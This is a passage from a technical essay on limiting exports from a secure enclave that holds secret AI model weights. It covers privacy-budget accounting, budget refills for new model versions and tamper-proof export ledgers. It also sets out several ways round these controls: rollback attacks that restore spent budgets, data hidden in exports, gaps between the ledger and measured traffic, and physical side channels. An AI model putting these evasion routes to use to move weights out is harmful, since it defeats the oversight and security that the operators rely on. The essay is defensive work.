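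Each report had an ε of 1 or 2, which is fairly strict. But the software renewed the allowance every day, and the daily total for the four kinds of data Apple announced first could reach 16. The actual maximum was 14 a day on iOS 10.1.1 and 6 on macOS 10.12.3, because one of the four did not yet work on Macs. Nothing limited the total over the life of the device, so at 16 a day it would reach 5,840 in a year.

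Unused allowance also carried over. Someone who typed no emoji for 20 days had a balance of 20. If they then typed two emoji in each of ten languages, the software could send ten reports that day and ten the next. In an enclave with the same rule, a researcher returning from a year's leave could export 1.2 gigabytes at once. So could a thief who kept an account looking harmless by exporting nothing for a year.

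Apple publicly explained that it limited the number of submissions per period, attached no identifiers and periodically deleted submissions from its servers. Tang and colleagues left open how much the lack of identifiers helps. Deletion would be a good reason for a refill if somebody could confirm that no copy survived. An enclave's operator cannot confirm this once a file has reached a university's computers, so researchers who delete old exports should not get the allowance back.

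Tang and colleagues called on Apple to reveal its settings, and Apple has since published some of them. In 2020, Rogers and colleagues quoted figures from Apple that put ε at 4 for each emoji report, with a daily total of 4. Tang and colleagues had found an ε of 1 for each emoji report on the Macs they examined. For websites visited in Safari, the daily total was 8, and the allowance still renewed every day.

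Rogers and colleagues compared several such systems. The last column here multiplies their monthly figures by twelve.

| System | ε per release | ε per day | ε per month | ε per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, articles read | 0.15 | – | 34.9 | 419 |
| Microsoft, app usage | 0.686 | 2.74 | 82.2 | 986 |
| Apple, emoji | 4 | 4 | 120 | 1,440 |
| Apple, Safari websites | 4 | 8 | 240 | 2,880 |
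| Google, Chrome home pages | 0.534 | 25.63 | 769 | 9,228 |

Google has one of the smallest values per release but by far the largest total, because Chrome could report every 30 minutes. But Google's and Microsoft's software stores the noisy answer it gave for a piece of data and sends it again until the data change. A repeated report adds little to what the company has already received, so the large totals apply only to people whose data keep changing.

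### New data, new allowance

*Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform* (Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that attaches the budget to the data and never refills it. Sage is designed for companies that keep training new models on a stream of customer data. It divides the stream into blocks, such as one per day, and gives each block a lifetime limit on ε. When a model is trained on several blocks, Sage counts the run's full ε against each block's limit. It permanently retires any block that reaches its limit.

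For example, a company might divide its data into monthly blocks, each with a limit of ε = 1. It trains one model on the data from January to March at ε = 0.5, and another on the data from February to April, also at 0.5. Together, the two runs use up the allowance for February and March and leave half the allowance for January and April. The data for May starts with a full allowance of 1.

Lécuyer and colleagues prove that the loss for the whole stream is only as large as the largest total for any one block, which is 1 here. This is because adding or removing one record changes a single block, and models trained on other blocks reveal nothing more about that record. So the company can keep training models as long as new data arrive fast enough. In tests on taxi rides and online advertisements, Sage kept up with 0.7 new models an hour and released them within a day. Older accounting methods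 could not support more than 0.5 an hour.

W3C's draft standard similarly gives each site a weekly budget in the browser. Once a site has spent its budget for one week's advertisements, the browser never refills it, and the site has to rely on advertisements from other weeks. An earlier proposal by Meta and Mozilla, which Tholoniat and colleagues describe, gave each site one central budget and refreshed it, for example every day, so a site could keep running queries on the same advertisements after each refresh.

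W3C calls the choice of one week between refills "largely arbitrary". A longer period lets a site spend more at once for the same average rate of loss, but a site that spends its budget too early must wait longer for new data.

Sage's guarantee has a condition that matters a great deal for weights. A new block may depend on old records only through results that Sage has already counted against their budget, or through events in the outside world that those records do not affect. For example, a recommendation model trained in January may influence what people watch in February, because Sage has already counted the model against the January block's budget. But if the company copied January's records into the February block, those records would get a second budget.

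### What is new in a new version

A fixed set of weights is like a data stream that stopped after its first block. Lécuyer and colleagues note that a system with a static database eventually runs out of budget, however careful its accounting. The same applies to an enclave with one unchanging model, so the passage of time alone doesn't justify refilling its budget.

But developers replace their models, and a new version contains some new secrets. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the running example's model after 18 months, when researchers have exported 45 of the permitted 62.5 gigabytes. Suppose also that a 100-megabyte adapter can describe the whole change.

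The new weights build directly on the old ones, so a thief who has pieced together the old model needs only another 100 megabytes to get the new one. The combined payload for both models is 125.1 gigabytes, and the export limit is half of that, or 62.55 gigabytes. Researchers who have already exported 45 gigabytes may therefore export another 17.55, only 50 megabytes more than they could have without the new version.

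If the operator gave the successor a fresh budget of 62.5 gigabytes instead, total exports could reach 107.5 gigabytes, or 86 percent of the joint payload. With a second successor and another refill, they could reach 170 gigabytes, more than the joint payload.

The calculation changes if the thief already has the old model, for example because it leaked or because the developer published it when the new version came out. The thief then needs only the 100-megabyte difference between the two models, and the 17.55 gigabytes that researchers may still export could hold that difference 175 times over. A developer who plans to publish old versions should therefore keep total exports from the successor below about 50 megabytes from the start, which is 50 kilobytes each for a thousand researchers.

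Few developers will know the size of the difference so precisely. Fine-tuning on a few megabytes of text can change every one of a trillion parameters. A thief with the old weights, the same text and the same settings could in principle repeat the fine-tuning without exporting anything. The operator would need a lower limit on the size of the new secret to justify a refill, but compression gives only an upper limit, as it does for the payload.

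The case for a separate budget is strongest for a model trained from new random numbers. But if the old model is still in the enclave, a program meant to study the new one might also be able to read the old one and hide pieces of it in an export. The ledger should therefore count each export against the budget of every model the program could have read.

| Change to the model | Addition to a half-payload budget |
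|---|---|
| The same weights under a new name | None |
| An adapter of 100 MB | 50 MB, if the old model stays secret |
| Fine-tuning that alters every weight | None, until somebody can show how much is new |
| A new training run of the same size | Up to 62.5 GB, once programs can no longer read the old model |

Even the last row may be too generous. Two models from one developer often share training data and methods, and one may have been trained on the other's answers. Lécuyer and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in Sage, where correlated records can together reveal what the limit on each was meant to hide.

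### Keys that renew themselves

Cryptographers have found a sound way to refill a leakage budget. In 2010, two groups published schemes that stay secure under "continual leakage", in which an attacker learns part of the secret key in every period, indefinitely. After each period, the computer replaces the key with an equivalent, freshly randomised one and erases the old one. The public key stays the same, so nobody else notices the change. The attacker may learn up to a fixed fraction of each key, but can't usefully combine parts of different keys.

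As a toy example of the earlier strings R and W xor R, suppose a computer stores the secret 1011 as the pair 0110 and 1101. To renew the pair, it draws a random string, say 0011, and xors both strings with it. The new strings are 0101 and 1110, which still combine to 1011. A thief who copied the first string before the renewal and the second one after it has 0110 and 1110, which combine to the useless string 1000.

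But the toy version is not safe against a hostile program that can read both strings at once. The program can combine them and send out the first bit of 1011 in January, the second in February, and so on. Renewing the strings does not help, because they combine to give the same secret every month.

The 2010 schemes resist such a program, even though they let the attacker run any practical computation on the whole key as long as its output is short enough. There can therefore be no practical way to convert the different keys into one common form, because the attacker could then send that form out bit by bit. A refill for weights would have to meet the same condition, as well as use fresh randomness and erase every old copy.

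### Weights in disguise

Many different weight files produce the same model. If somebody swaps two units in a neural network and moves all their connections with them, the file changes but the model's outputs do not. An operator could use this to change the file at regular intervals, so that pieces stolen in March would not line up with pieces stolen in January.

Brown and colleagues tested this defence, which they trace to a 2023 proposal by Shlegeris. They rotated some of the weights in the attention layers instead of swapping units. Attention layers are the parts of a model that relate words to one another.

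They found that an attacker could realign the weights of a layer despite the changes. In an experiment on one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small public model, they recovered useful weights after only tens of training steps. Recovering the whole model at once was much harder.

That difficulty is a poor reason to refill a budget, though it might slow a thief down. The experiment tested only one attack on one small model, and a later attack may do better. In an enclave, a hostile program could also read the complete weights and undo the disguise before exporting anything, much like the program that combines the two strings. The defence would not hinder distillation either, because it is designed to leave the model's answers unchanged.

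The defence would also hinder research. Each transformation would change some of the activations inside an attention layer, so a researcher could not compare those exported in January with those exported in March. The operator could convert all exports to one fixed form, but then a thief could also combine pieces exported at different times.

### Models that lose their value

The remaining argument for a refill is that an old model is worth less, so leaking its weights may do less harm, even though age doesn't undo earlier exports.

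For example, suppose a model's value halves every year and the operator refills a total of 1.25 gigabytes of export budget every month. A thief who needs 99 months to export the payload ends up with 0.3 percent of the original value. If the payload's size also halves every year, the thief finishes after 24 months and gets a quarter of the value.

A monthly allowance can be safe for a model with a short useful life, but only because the number of months is limited. The allowance is then a lifetime budget that researchers receive in instalments. The operator should write down the total and the date of the last instalment, because otherwise the instalments are likely to continue for as long as anyone finds the model interesting.

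The clearest sign that a model has lost its value is that the developer publishes the weights, which leaves nothing in that file to protect. A model that anyone may download is nearly as good a sign if it does equally well at whatever made the secret one valuable. A public model with the same number of parameters would not be enough, since size is a poor guide to ability, and neither would the passage of time alone. Withdrawal from sale is weak evidence, because a developer may withdraw a model for being too expensive to run or too dangerous.

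The answer also depends on who might steal the model. A two-year-old model may no longer interest a rival company but may still attract a criminal who wants one without safety filters. If the concern is that the model can break into computer networks, its age matters less than whether defenders have fixed the weaknesses it can find. Old weights can also endanger newer models, because someone who holds them can search at leisure for prompts that defeat the safety training, then try them on a successor still in use.

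It would be best to agree on the tests before the budget runs out, when nobody is waiting for an export, and to have people who don't need the extra allowance apply them. Exports can't be taken back, so the operator should raise the limit in small steps. If the operator adds 6.25 gigabytes after a favourable review instead of refilling all 62.5, a mistake in the review can expose at most 5 percent of the payload rather than half.

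## Keeping the ledger correct for months

Budgets for people, projects, institutions and the model depend on a running total that stays correct through crashes, repairs and staff changes. If each of the thousand researchers in the running example makes ten exports a month, the ledger has to record 240,000 exports in 24 months, and a single missing entry can leave a file of any size out of the total.

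### Charging one export

Suppose files can leave only through a gate, a computer that does nothing except release approved exports. When a researcher asks to export a table, the gate takes seven steps.

1. It identifies the person and the project, which determine the institution and therefore all four budgets that apply.
2. It puts the file into a standard form by deleting comments and hidden fields, sorting the rows and writing every number to an agreed number of digits. This leaves less room for hidden data (the order of 1,000 rows alone can carry about 8,500 bits) and lets the gate recognise copies of earlier exports.
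3. It computes the charge by a rule fixed in advance, along with the file's fingerprint, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes.
4. It reserves the charge against all four budgets in one operation. If any budget has too little left, the request fails and all four stay as they were.
5. Once the reservation is in permanent storage and a reviewer has approved the content, it releases exactly the file with that fingerprint.
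6. It settles the charge by making the reservation final. If the reviewer refused the file, the gate returns the reservation, minus the few bits that a refusal reveals.
7. It writes a permanent record of the person, project, time, fingerprint, charge and new balances.

The fingerprint prevents a simple fraud, in which somebody gets a small file charged and approved and then swaps it for a larger one.

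### What goes wrong in another order

If the gate releases the file before it has stored the reservation, a crash between the two steps leaves the export out of the ledger. Anyone who can crash the gate at will can do this repeatedly. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes the same fault in a program that allows ten guesses at a PIN. The program adds one to a counter and then checks the guess. If the programmer leaves out the command that forces the new count onto the disk, an attacker can crash the machine after each guess, before the new count is saved, and keep guessing forever.

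If the gate stores the reservation first, a crash can leave a researcher charged for a file that never arrived, which is a milder problem. The gate should not refund the charge, because part of the file may already have left. It can instead resend the file and charge almost nothing, as it does for any other copy.

The gate must send the stored file instead of rerunning the experiment. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) warns that repeated runs with fresh noise let an analyst average the noise away.

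An experiment can leak information before it produces any file. In *MammothDP*, Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026) timed a program that trains a differentially private model with ε = 0.1. In a deliberately tiny test, with a training set of three records, they used the running time alone to recognise 29 percent of the runs that included a particular extra record, while wrongly flagging 0.2 percent of the others. If the guarantee on the finished model had also covered running time, with a negligible δ, they could have recognised at most about 0.22 percent of those runs at the same false-positive rate.

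An earlier system blocked repeated answers but not repeated runs, so an attacker could rerun a query and time each run. Kirschte and colleagues therefore limit the computation itself. If outsiders can observe running times, the gate should likewise reserve a maximum charge before the experiment starts and return whatever the export does not use.

### Spending the same allowance twice

Suppose an institution has 30 megabytes left, and two of its researchers each ask for 20 megabytes at different gates at the same moment.

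| Moment | Gate A | Gate B | Balance in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the balance | | 30 MB |
| 2 | | Reads the balance | 30 MB |
| 3 | Writes a new balance of 10 MB and releases its file | | 10 MB |
| 4 | | Writes a new balance of 10 MB and releases its file | 10 MB |

The institution has exported 40 megabytes against a balance of 30, and the ledger still shows 10 megabytes left. Both gates subtracted correctly, but gate B used a balance that was already out of date.

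One remedy is to number the entries. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) describes a ledger service in which every request to add an entry must include the entry's position. If both gates try to write entry 501, only one succeeds. The other must reread the ledger, finds 10 megabytes left, and refuses the export request.

Another remedy is to divide the balance between the gates beforehand, so that they don't need to communicate. With 15 megabytes each, neither gate could have released a 20-megabyte file. This is wasteful but safe. It may suit a developer with several weight enclaves, because Thiergart and colleagues forbid direct network connections between enclaves. Without a split, the enclaves would have to share a ledger in the wider protected network outside.

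### Why a restart can restore a spent budget

In computing, "enclave" also has a narrower meaning. A hardware enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor that runs a program so that even the machine's operating system cannot read or change the program's memory. Running the ledger in one would stop a dishonest administrator from editing balances. Eichner and colleagues at Google use a ledger of this kind to control how often analysts may use data from people's devices.

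A hardware enclave loses its memory when it restarts, so the ledger program has to save its balances on an ordinary disk. It can encrypt and sign them, which prevents anyone from reading or altering them. But an attacker who controls the disk can carry out a rollback attack by returning an older copy, whose signature is still valid because the copy is genuine.

*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) illustrates a rollback attack with a bank account that holds 300. The owner pays out 100 and then 200, restarts the program from the first saved state, and has 300 to spend again. An attacker can also start two copies of the program from one saved state, and each copy will spend the full balance without any sign of the other. With an export ledger, either attack restores a budget that researchers have already used.

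The threat also applies to the messaging service Signal, which lets people recover secret keys with a short PIN and runs the recovery program in hardware enclaves. According to Angel and colleagues, a compromised cloud provider could guess a few PINs, crash the program, restore the old count of failed attempts and try again, unless the service has a defence against rollback. *Chimera* (2026) notes that hardware enclaves still do not prevent rollback by themselves.

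### Counters and copies

The basic defence is a monotonic counter, a number that can only go up. Each time the ledger saves its state, it raises the counter and writes the new number into the saved copy. After a restart, it rejects any copy whose number is lower than the counter's.

Matetic and colleagues tested the counters that Intel supplied with its SGX hardware enclaves. Each update took 80 to 250 milliseconds, and the memory wore out after 1.05 million writes. A program that saved its state every 250 milliseconds would reach that limit in about three days. An export ledger that recorded 10,000 exports a month, with two writes for each, would take more than four years. A more worrying result was that reinstalling Intel's software or removing a battery from the machine deleted all the counters.

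Newer hardware can protect a whole virtual machine instead of a single program, but *CVM-Store* (2026) reports that such machines have no monotonic counters and need a trusted outside party. *CVM-Store* saves changes in groups, and a crash can lose one group in its safer mode or two in its faster mode. In an export ledger, losing a group would remove every export recorded in it from the total, so the gate should hold each file until the outside party has confirmed the group that records its export.

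ROTE uses a set of machines as the outside party. Whenever the program saves its state, hardware enclaves on the other machines store the new counter value, and after a restart the program asks them for it. To tolerate f compromised machines and u unreachable ones, the group needs

n = f + 2u + 1

machines, so tolerating one of each takes four. An attacker can defeat *ROTE* only by resetting every machine to its initial state. In an export ledger, that would make all the balances look untouched, and anyone who had written down last week's total would notice.

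Nimble relies on small programs called endorsers, which run in hardware enclaves and keep the latest entry of each ledger in memory. An endorser has no command for returning to an earlier entry. A user who asks for the latest entry sends a random number, and a majority of the endorsers must sign that number together with their answer, so nobody can pass off an old answer as new. A ledger that has to last longer than its machines will need new endorsers, and when the operator replaces them, the old ones sign their final state and erase their keys before the new ones take over.

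Chu and colleagues instead copy the disk itself to other machines, which protects any program without changes to its code.

| Defence | Measured cost | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's SGX counter | 80–250 ms per update | Nobody resets the counter memory or the software |
| ROTE | 1–2 ms per update on a local network | At most f compromised and u unreachable machines |
| Nimble | About 3 ms per request in memory, or 30 ms with cloud storage | Working hardware enclaves and a surviving majority of endorsers |
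| Rollbaccine | At most 19% overhead in most tests, but a 71% loss of throughput in a mail-server test | Working hardware enclaves and a machine that still has the data |

With 10,000 exports a month, the gate releases one about every four minutes. Even the slowest of these defences is fast enough for that, so the operator should choose by what each one relies on. Angel et al. and Chu et al. both assume that attackers can't tamper with the hardware, but a weight enclave has staff who can touch its machines. It would therefore be wise to keep copies of the ledger in different buildings under different administrators, with at least one at an outside body, so that no single person can reset them all.

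Chu and colleagues also distinguish detecting a rollback from recovering from one. A ledger that can only detect rollbacks has to stop when it finds one. This is acceptable for an export gate, because a closed gate delays research but leaks nothing. Operators may also have good reason to return to an earlier state, for example after a faulty update, and *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) proposes a way to make such rollbacks secure and auditable. An export ledger could return to older software this way, but it would have to keep every entry made since the update.

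### Receipts and outside checks

These defences protect the ledger from tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator's account of what it contains. Burnat designed an audit protocol for document-search services that lets a third party check a privacy ledger without seeing the documents.

Before an audit period begins, the provider publishes a fingerprint of its rules, including the budgets, the amount of noise and the largest coalition it allows for, so that it cannot quietly change them later. During the period, it adds a record of every query to an append-only log, where old entries cannot be changed. The log is a Merkle tree. The provider combines the records' fingerprints in pairs, then repeats this with the results until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. Changing any old record would change the root. Proving that a record is in a log of 240,000 takes about 18 fingerprints.

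After each query, the provider publishes the new root and gives the account a signed receipt. The receipt contains fingerprints of the question and the answer, the record's position in the log, and the root. Account holders later pass their receipts to the verifier. If any receipt has no matching record, the verifier knows the log is false.

Each record also includes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the service followed its rules and reveals nothing else about the data. The random numbers used to generate the noise stay secret even from the verifier, because anyone who knew them could subtract the noise from the answers.

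If an enclave adopted this protocol, a verifier who never saw an export could check that:

- the budgets in force are the ones the operator published at the start;
- each version of the log contains the whole of the previous one;
- the charges add up correctly and stay within every budget;
- every receipt that a researcher hands over matches an entry.

A researcher who still has the file could also recompute its fingerprint and size to confirm the charge.

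Burnat expects verifiers to check a random sample of records. If a fraction β of the records break the rules, a sample of s records finds at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − β)^s

Checking about 1,400 records is enough to detect a one percent violation rate with a one-in-a-million chance of missing it, and Burnat estimates that this takes 11 seconds. But a sample of 1,400 from a month's 10,000 exports would miss a single false entry 86 percent of the time, and that entry might hide a very large file. An enclave has few enough exports to check them all, which would take 80 seconds a month at Burnat's estimate of 8 milliseconds per proof. However, proofs about large files might be much slower to produce than proofs about searches.

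Receipts have a more serious weakness in an enclave. Burnat's protocol needs at least one honest account holder to submit receipts, which works when a provider omits honest customers' records. But a thief who bribes an administrator to let a file out without an entry will not submit a receipt. The log would look complete, and only a separate measurement of outgoing traffic could reveal the theft.

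The log also sends out data. One 32-byte root after each of 240,000 exports comes to 7.7 megabytes. The ledger should count this, because hostile software that could influence the roots could hide data in them. The fingerprint of a very short export can also reveal its content, since an outsider could compute the fingerprints of "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. Adding a random number to the file before taking the fingerprint prevents this.

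### Exports that bypass the gate

Even a perfect ledger records only what passes through the gate. A researcher who copies characters from a screen by hand, at 60 a minute for eight hours a day, takes out about 18 kilobytes a day if each character carries five bits, or 360 kilobytes in 20 working days. Under the half-payload budget, each researcher's average share is 2.6 megabytes a month, so the notes would add about 14 percent. Under the one-percent budget, the share is 52 kilobytes, and the notes would be about seven times that. An operator with a strict budget therefore has to keep notebooks inside the enclave or scan them and count them against the budget.

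A camera is much faster. If every block of four pixels on an ordinary high-definition screen carries one bit, a photograph captures 65 kilobytes, and 40 photographs capture 2.6 megabytes, which is a month's share. Thiergart and colleagues ban cameras, microphones and all wireless devices from the rooms where people handle protected models.

Nobody can search a visitor's memory. A person who memorises a hundred digits leaves with about 330 bits, which is far too little to rebuild a model but enough for a short secret such as a password.

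Physical media are the biggest danger, because one two-terabyte drive can hold the whole uncompressed model. Every drive that leaves needs its own ledger entry for its full capacity, unless somebody can verify that the unused part is empty. Thiergart and colleagues also require two people to authorise critical operations involving protected models. Releasing a drive should count as a critical operation.

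Finally, routine maintenance lets data leave the enclave in ways that people rarely think of as exports, such as crash reports to a supplier, monitoring data, off-site backups and broken disks sent out for repair. The operator should list all of these routes before opening the enclave, then either close each one or count the data that leaves through it toward the model's total.

### A rate cap for when the ledger fails

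A hardware rate cap limits the damage if somebody corrupts the ledger or finds a way around it on the network. The most that can leave in 30 days is

cap in bits per second × 2,592,000 seconds ÷ 8 bytes

| Cap | Most that can leave in 30 days | Time to send the 125 GB payload | Time to send a 10 MB file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 324 GB | 12 days | 80 seconds |
| 100 kilobits per second | 32.4 GB | 116 days | 13 minutes |
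| 10 kilobits per second | 3.24 GB | 3.2 years | 2.2 hours |

If the ledger failed completely, a cap of one megabit per second would still let more than two and a half payloads leave in a month, so it would be a poor backstop for this model. A cap of 100 kilobits per second would limit the exposure to about a quarter of the payload each month.

However, the thief may already have the legitimate exports. If researchers have used the full 62.5-gigabyte budget and the thief has collected all of it, the thief needs only another 62.5 gigabytes, which would take 58 days to send at 100 kilobits per second. The operator therefore has to discover a failed ledger in well under 58 days. The ten-kilobit-per-second cap would extend the deadline to 19 months, but researchers would wait hours for an ordinary file.

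The backstop works only if it does not fail when the ledger does. It should be a separate device that shares no software with the gate, and the ledger's administrators should not be able to change its speed. It does not prevent people from taking information out on drives, cameras or notebooks.

### Comparing the ledger with the traffic

Somebody who does not run the ledger should regularly compare its total with the reading from a separate meter on the outgoing cable, to find a failure in time. The two figures will never match exactly, because networks add addresses to each packet and resend lost packets. If the ledger shows 2.6 gigabytes for a month and the auditors accept an unexplained difference of two percent, a thief could take 52 megabytes a month without raising an alarm. Over 24 months, that is 1.25 gigabytes, or one percent of the payload. The operator can subtract this amount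 from the budget at the start.

If the meter shows more data leaving than the ledger accounts for, the gate should close until somebody finds the reason. If it shows less, the likely causes are files that people carried out on drives or reservations the gate never settled. The auditors should also count the drives.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests how a developer might organise such checks. Internal auditors report to the company's board instead of to the managers they examine, and can test whether logging, access controls and weight protection work in live operation. Gomez and colleagues consider schedules from annual to continuous. With a 58-day deadline, an annual audit of the ledger would come too late, so the comparison with traffic should run automatically every day, and people should examine the results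 at least monthly.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues for outside auditors and says every finding should state its assumptions and lapse when they stop being true. For an export budget, the assumption most likely to fail is the size of the payload. An auditor's approval of the 62.5-gigabyte limit should lapse as soon as somebody shows how to compress such a model below 125 gigabytes.

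### Warnings, appeals and changes of staff

A budget that runs out without notice can ruin a project, so each institution should get early warnings about its own share. If an institution has used 940 megabytes of its 1.25 gigabytes after 12 months, it will run out in month 16 at that rate. The ledger can calculate this date and send a warning while the institution still has time to move analysis into the enclave. As with reassignments of unused budget, warnings about the model's total should come only on fixed dates and in round numbers.

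Researchers will sometimes dispute a charge. Brundage and colleagues want companies under audit to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions, and researchers deserve the same chance. An appeal panel might decide that a charge should go to a project instead of a person, or that the gate failed to recognise a copy. The panel should lower the model's total only to correct an error in the charge.

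The administrator should correct a mistake by adding a new entry and leaving the old one unchanged. If the gate recorded a 40-megabyte file as 4 megabytes, the new entry should deduct the missing 36 and include the reason and the names of the two people who approved the correction. If this pushes an institution's balance below zero, the institution cannot export again until it receives more allowance.

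Over two years, many of the people involved will also change jobs. When a researcher leaves, the operator should close their account that day and cancel any open reservations. When an administrator leaves, the operator should replace the signing keys that person could use. Recording the reason for every exception helps the next administrator, who would otherwise have to guess why one project has three times the usual allowance.

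New staff should also practise recovering the ledger after a crash. The obvious step, restoring last night's backup, erases today's charges just as a rollback attack would. The gate has to stay closed until staff have added the missing entries from the other copies of the ledger and from researchers' receipts, and checked the result against the traffic meter.
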